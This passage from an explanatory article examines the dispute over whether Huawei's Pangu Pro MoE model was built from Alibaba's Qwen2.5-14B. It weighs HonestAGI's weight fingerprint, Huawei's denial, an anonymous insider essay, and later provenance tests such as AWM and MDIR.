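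Pangu's scores are also less exceptional than they look from the average. Pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, which the paper attributes to natural variation among models trained with the same methods. If so, a lab that closely followed Alibaba's published recipe might also score about 0.9. Pangu's 0.927 is not far above that, and its score for Q is lower. The scores for V and O were the highest, but HonestAGI conceded in the repository that some other models also overlap in those two matrices.

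The group answered that one or two overlaps could be coincidence, but that Pangu had too many. That argument depends on each overlap being separate evidence, but the parts of a layer learn together from the same data, so something that makes two models' Q curves similar may well do the same to their K curves, biases and layer norms. The paper's p-values have a related problem. The standard calculation treats the 48 layers as independent observations, but neighbouring layers usually have similar spreads, so it makes a match look less likely to be chance than it is.

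Some users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, argued at the time that standard deviations were not enough to judge whether two models were related. The Ukrainian site dev.ua reported that critics also said the method found correlations between unrelated models and the paper cited studies that did not exist. At least one of the paper's references is wrong. It credits Sadasivan and colleagues with a 2023 paper on "watermarked explanations", when the work it describes is their *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* Bad references suggest that nobody checked the paper carefully, though they don't make its measurements wrong.

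The paper also gives Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. This is a smaller fault than it looks, because Huawei's own documents contain the same inconsistency.

The paper lists six names, with no employer or university beyond the "Honest AGI Community". TMTPost reports that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Anonymity matters little for the measurements, since anyone can download both models and repeat them. But Yoon and colleagues also accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and wrote that the main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct". Anonymity matters more for these accusations, because readers can't infer what anyone knew from the spread of some weights.

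The claim of a possible copyright violation is weak because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, which allowed Huawei to build on the model if it kept the required notices. The serious part of the accusation is that Huawei concealed the model's origin.

### Huawei's denial and the Qwen copyright notice

Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, replied on 5 July that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Incremental training would include upcycling Qwen and training the result, so the lab was directly denying HonestAGI's main claim. The lab also described the model as the first large model built entirely on Ascend chips. It offered no training records. Copies of the model saved in the first days of training would have been especially useful,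 because a model that started from Qwen's weights would still have resembled them closely at that stage.

The lab did acknowledge using other developers' code. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) quotes it as saying that some basic components drew on code from other open-source language models, and that it had followed the licences and "clearly marked copyright declarations" in the source files. The lab did not name the models.

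TMTPost reports that the accusers found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's released code and cited it as evidence. The same line is at the top of the Qwen2 file in Hugging Face's transformers library, which many developers adapt for their own models. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused that code, but it fits Huawei's account at least as well as HonestAGI's. Anyone who adapts the file has to leave the notice in place, and a team trying to hide a link to Qwen would have had good reason to delete it.

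Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. Reuters could not contact HonestAGI or find out who was behind it.

### An anonymous insider's account

In the early hours of 6 July, someone published a long essay in Chinese on GitHub, in a repository called *True Story of Pangu*. The author claimed to be on the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab and accused another group in the lab of repeated taoke. Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote the essay, and the author warns that part of it comes from colleagues.

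According to the author, the other group first did this with a dense model of 135 billion weights, which it presented as an improved version of an older Pangu model. The author says it was really Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B with extra layers and wider feed-forward blocks. The old Pangu model had 107 layers and the new one had 82, and parts of the code still contained the name Qwen.

The second major case in this account is Pangu Pro MoE. The author says the group continued training Qwen2.5-14B while telling colleagues that it had enlarged its own model of 7 billion weights. After only a few days of training, the author recalls, the model matched the team's existing 38-billion-weight model in internal tests. If true, this would be strong evidence of borrowed weights, because a model trained from random weights can't normally catch up so quickly. Even if the group did enlarge a smaller Huawei model,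 that would contradict the claim that Huawei trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch.

The author also accuses the group of building a 718-billion-weight model from DeepSeek-V3. But the author insists that another Huawei team honestly trained two large models on Ascend chips, one with 135 billion weights and one with 718 billion, and describes that work with obvious pride.

To prove they were on the team, the author describes its internal structure, its work trips to Suzhou and a Saturday tea where staff ate crayfish. These details suggest some knowledge of the lab, but don't confirm anything about the models. The author says they didn't use internal records because they feared being discovered. The essay came out two days after HonestAGI's paper, so its agreement with the paper is not independent confirmation. HonestAGI reported receiving similar messages from several people who said they worked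 on Pangu, but acknowledged that it could not verify their identities.

Parts of the essay complicate HonestAGI's case. HonestAGI suspected that Huawei had changed the vocabulary to hide the link to Qwen, but the author says the change was made because managers had ordered the Pangu models to share one vocabulary. The author also concedes that the paper's analysis may not have been strong enough, and was surprised that it found so much similarity. The author says the group trained the model for so long to remove traces of Qwen that the same computing power could have produced a comparable model from scratch, and had heard from colleagues that the group even used bad data on purpose. A fingerprint that survived this would be very durable, and HonestAGI had not tested its method under anything like those conditions.

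### What has happened since

HonestAGI's original repository disappeared from GitHub within days, and it is not publicly known who removed it. Copies survive on the Wayback Machine and in a re-uploaded repository, which its owner made read-only on 31 July 2025.

In March 2026 the director of Noah's Ark Lab, who had also led the Pangu project, left Huawei after nearly nine years. The headline of Digitimes' article, *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy*, links the departure to the dispute, but the article reports no evidence that one caused the other. The former director has reportedly founded an AI agent start-up.

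Huawei has continued to release open models under the name openPangu, including one with 718 billion weights. HonestAGI could not check the claim about DeepSeek-V3 at the time because Huawei had not yet published a model of that size. Outsiders can now examine one, though the essay describes two such models with different origins. Researchers have also used the standard-deviation fingerprint. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), for example, uses it as one of the baselines for a new test of whether two models are related.

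## Can weight comparisons prove that one model came from another?

A detailed weight comparison can show beyond reasonable doubt that two models have a common origin. HonestAGI's standard-deviation fingerprint is too coarse to show this for a model that has had as much later training as HonestAGI alleges Pangu Pro MoE had. A test called MDIR gives much stronger evidence that Pangu's weights are related to those of Qwen2.5-14B, though the latest version of the MDIR paper lists Pangu under "unclear origin".

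### How HonestAGI's method did in later tests

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested eight fingerprinting methods on LeaFBench, their benchmark of 149 models from seven families. They used each method to judge whether one model came from the other in 1,937 pairs. HonestAGI's method was the most accurate, at 99.6%.

Accuracy makes every method here look better than it is, because most of the pairs are unrelated. One method that compares models' answers had 87.9% accuracy even though it could barely tell related pairs from unrelated ones. A stricter measure is the share of derived models a method catches while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the unrelated pairs. HonestAGI's method still caught 99.2%.

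However, most of the derived models in LeaFBench are ordinary fine-tunes, merges or compressed versions. None is a dense model that someone converted into an MoE and gave a new tokenizer, as Huawei would have had to do with Qwen.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, August 2026) reported weaker results for HonestAGI's method. Of the pairs it tested, 27 matched models from different developers, ten matched different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and 20 matched a pretrained model with a further-trained version of it. The method separated the last group perfectly from the series pairs, but it often scored pairs from different developers higher than series pairs. When one pair is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the series pair scores higher only 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

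The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. On LeaFBench, a method has to spot derived models. In Chen and colleagues' tables, every such model scored at least 0.997 against its base, so a high threshold picks them out easily. Their harder task is to grade more distant relations, such as those between different sizes of model in a series. Developers usually train these separately, so they share a recipe but no weights, and a test of derivation doesn't need to tell them from unrelated models.

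Pangu's score of 0.927 is hard to interpret because it is lower than any of the fine-tuned models' scores. It can't be compared with the 0.92 line that Chen and colleagues draw in one of their plots to separate related models from unrelated ones, because they rescaled the plotted scores to run from 0 to 1 and did not give the formula.

It is also unclear whether they rescaled the scores in their tables. If they didn't, five of the 27 independent pairs scored above Pangu and Qwen's 0.927, and the highest, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's early 7B model, reached 0.956. If they used the most common rescaling for correlations, that highest pair's original score was 0.912. Either way, models from different companies can score about as high as Pangu and Qwen, so 0.927 is less unusual than it looked in Yoon and colleagues' comparison.

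Chen and colleagues propose two measures. The first sums the squared weights in each matrix and correlates the totals across layers, which raises the 65.5% to 85%. For the attention matrices, this is almost the same as HonestAGI's measure, because the sum of squares determines the spread when the weights average about zero. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the feed-forward blocks, which the new measure includes. The second measure compares the main directions in which the matrices of two related models act, and it falls as one of them receives more training. Llama 3.1 8B's similarity to the original was 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 examples and 0.889 after fine-tuning on 52,000.

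### Comparing the weights themselves

A test that uses more of the weights must account for reordering, because someone can shuffle the numbers inside a network consistently without changing its answers. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a direct comparison gave Llama 2 7B and a reordered copy a similarity of only 0.39. The paper's own method, GhostSpec, compares combinations of the attention matrices that reordering leaves unchanged, and it scored the same copy at 1.00. It gave the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B 0.29 but gave 0.9999 to Camelidae-8x7B, an MoE that its developers built from Llama 2 7B, so turning a dense model into an MoE does not always hide its origin.

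AWM, a method published at the ICLR conference in 2026, matches up the layers of two models and compares the geometry of their attention matrices. In Chen and colleagues' tables, AWM gave every derived model a score of at least 0.997 and all 27 independent pairs scores below 0.01. One of those pairs is Yi-6B and Llama 2 7B. Comparing their dimensions could not rule out that one came from the other, but AWM gave the pair 0.007, which is good evidence that 01.AI did not start Yi-6B from Llama's weights. HonestAGI's method gave it 0.89.

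AWM also scored almost every pair of models from the same series near zero, as it should if the developers trained those models separately. The exception was Mistral 7B and the MoE model Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 0.67. Chen and colleagues count them as two sizes of one series, but one would expect that score if Mistral AI had upcycled Mistral 7B into Mixtral.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which came out before Pangu Pro MoE, uses the hidden units' lack of a natural order to calculate exact p-values. If two models are independent, shuffling the hidden units of one should not affect how closely it resembles the other. The test makes many shuffled copies of one model and checks whether the original matches the other model more closely than the copies do. If the original is a closer match than all of 99 copies, the chance of this happening with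 independent models is 1 in 100. The p-values are exact only under certain assumptions, chiefly that training treats all the hidden units alike.

### How MDIR works

Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, introduced MDIR in the first version of the paper that Zhang and Goldstein revised in 2026. The test begins with the embeddings, the block of weights that holds one row of *n* numbers for each token. It has four steps:

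1. Take the tokens that both models' vocabularies contain, and line up their rows in two tables, E for the first model and E′ for the second.
2. Find the orthogonal matrix U that brings E as close as possible to E′. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the rows without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Standard software finds the best one directly from the product of the two tables.
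3. Choose one entry from each row of U, with no two in the same column, so that their sum is as large as possible. This choice is a permutation, a way of pairing the first model's *n* positions with the second's. The sum is the trace, *c*.
4. Estimate the probability of such a large trace in unrelated models, using p = n! × exp(−c²/2).

If the second model is an exact copy, U only restores the original order of the numbers, so each chosen entry is 1 and *c* equals *n*. If the models are unrelated, U looks like a random rotation and all its entries are small.

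If the rotation were random and the permutation fixed in advance, the trace would be close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1, and its chance of reaching a large value *c* would be roughly exp(−c²/2). But the test picks the best of n! possible permutations after looking at the data, so the formula multiplies that chance by n!. To call two models related, Zhang requires a p-value below 2 × 10^-23.

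Zhang and Goldstein tried the method on a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a different tokenizer. This model has 896 numbers in each row, and 896! is about 10^2,258, so the trace has to be large to overcome the allowance for searching. The trace was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10^-20,806. A trace of 94.5 would not be significant, because *c* must exceed about 102 before the formula gives a number below 1. Unrelated models would be expected to give a trace of about 94.5, because the largest entries of all the rows in a random rotation of this size add up to about 96.

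### The result for Pangu

MDIR matches the rows of Pangu's and Qwen's embeddings by token, because the models have different vocabularies and we would learn little from comparing the rows in order. Zhang found 101,486 tokens that the two models share, about two-thirds of Pangu's vocabulary.

Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei's engineers had filled the rows for tokens that Qwen lacks with random numbers. Zhang argues that even if the engineers had replaced every row, training should gradually bring the rows for shared tokens closer to Qwen's again. The inherited layers would presumably still be tuned to information in the old positions. The test on the retokenised Qwen2.5-0.5B suggests that a link can survive such a change.

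For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, the trace was 3,862 out of a possible 5,120. With rows of that length, any trace above about 278 gives a p-value below 1. The table compares this result with pairs whose relation is known. The traces are derived from the published p-values and the formula, except those for Pangu and the retokenised model.

| Pair | Relation | Trace as share of maximum | p-value |
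|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and its Instruct version | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10^-171,931 |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | 99.9% | 10^-3,622,265 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Continued pretraining | 71% | 10^-1,384,545 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and a retokenised version | New tokenizer | 36% | 10^-20,806 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | Disputed | 75% | 10^-3,222,373 |

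The shares are easier to compare than the p-values, which depend heavily on model size. By this measure, Pangu is about as close to Qwen2.5-14B as Qwen2.5-7B is to the model Alibaba trained it from. Zhang also found strong matches in the attention matrices and in the experts that process every token, so the link extends beyond the embeddings.

The p-values shouldn't be taken literally. Zhang calls the estimate "coarse and imprecise", and its proof assumes that one model's embeddings are random draws from a bell curve. This assumption fits a model before training, but training gives the embeddings structure that the proof doesn't account for.

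Tests on unrelated models better show whether the method raises false alarms. MDIR found no significant link between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The test on DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 is especially useful because they have similar architectures, as Pangu and Qwen do.

Zhang's comparison with another method, REEF, shows that models trained separately can still get a high similarity score. REEF gives two models the same text and compares the numbers their layers produce. It scored some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B above 0.8, although Meta and Alibaba had trained the models separately. Models that learn from trillions of tokens of similar text may represent it in similar ways. MDIR found nothing significant for the same pair.

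Zhang concluded in 2025 that Pangu Pro MoE reuses Qwen's weights. The revised paper uses the more cautious label "unclear origin". But if the 2025 measurements are right, derivation from Qwen is by far the most likely explanation, and Huawei's denial is hard to reconcile with them. Outsiders can check the measurements on an ordinary PC in under an hour.

### What a match leaves open

Two models can also match because they started from the same random numbers. Zhang trained four small models, using two random starting points and two collections of text. Models with the same starting point matched even when trained on different text, while models with different starting points did not match even when trained on the same text. This is good evidence that similar training data alone doesn't produce a match, but it also means a match does not always show that one finished model came from another.

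A shared starting point is a far-fetched explanation for the similarity between Pangu and Alibaba's model. Huawei and Alibaba would have had to generate the same random initial weights by chance, for models with different vocabularies. Even then, many of the matching rows would probably have belonged to different tokens.

A match also doesn't show which model came first. MDIR gives the same result if the two models are swapped, and it would also report a match between two models that both descend from a third. Investigators need dates or records to establish which model came from the other. Zhang relied on release dates. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-14B about nine months before Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE.

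Weight comparisons also can't show whether a developer had permission to use the original model. These tests don't distinguish a licensed, fully credited derivative from a secret copy. For example, many of the derived models in LeaFBench come from developers who openly named the original on Hugging Face.

A negative result doesn't prove that a model is original either. Developers can defeat some tests by disguising a copied model, and Zhang warns that an insignificant result in MDIR's first stage does not rule out copying. Shao and colleagues note that few researchers have studied how well fingerprints survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Most published success rates come from tests on models whose makers had no reason to hide where the models came from.

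None of these tests works on a model that a company offers only through an API. The four methods in LeaFBench that rely on a model's answers did much worse, and the best of them ranked a derived model above an unrelated one only 71% of the time. ModelBest's bamboo-slip test was more convincing, but it depends on a kind of private training data that few developers have.
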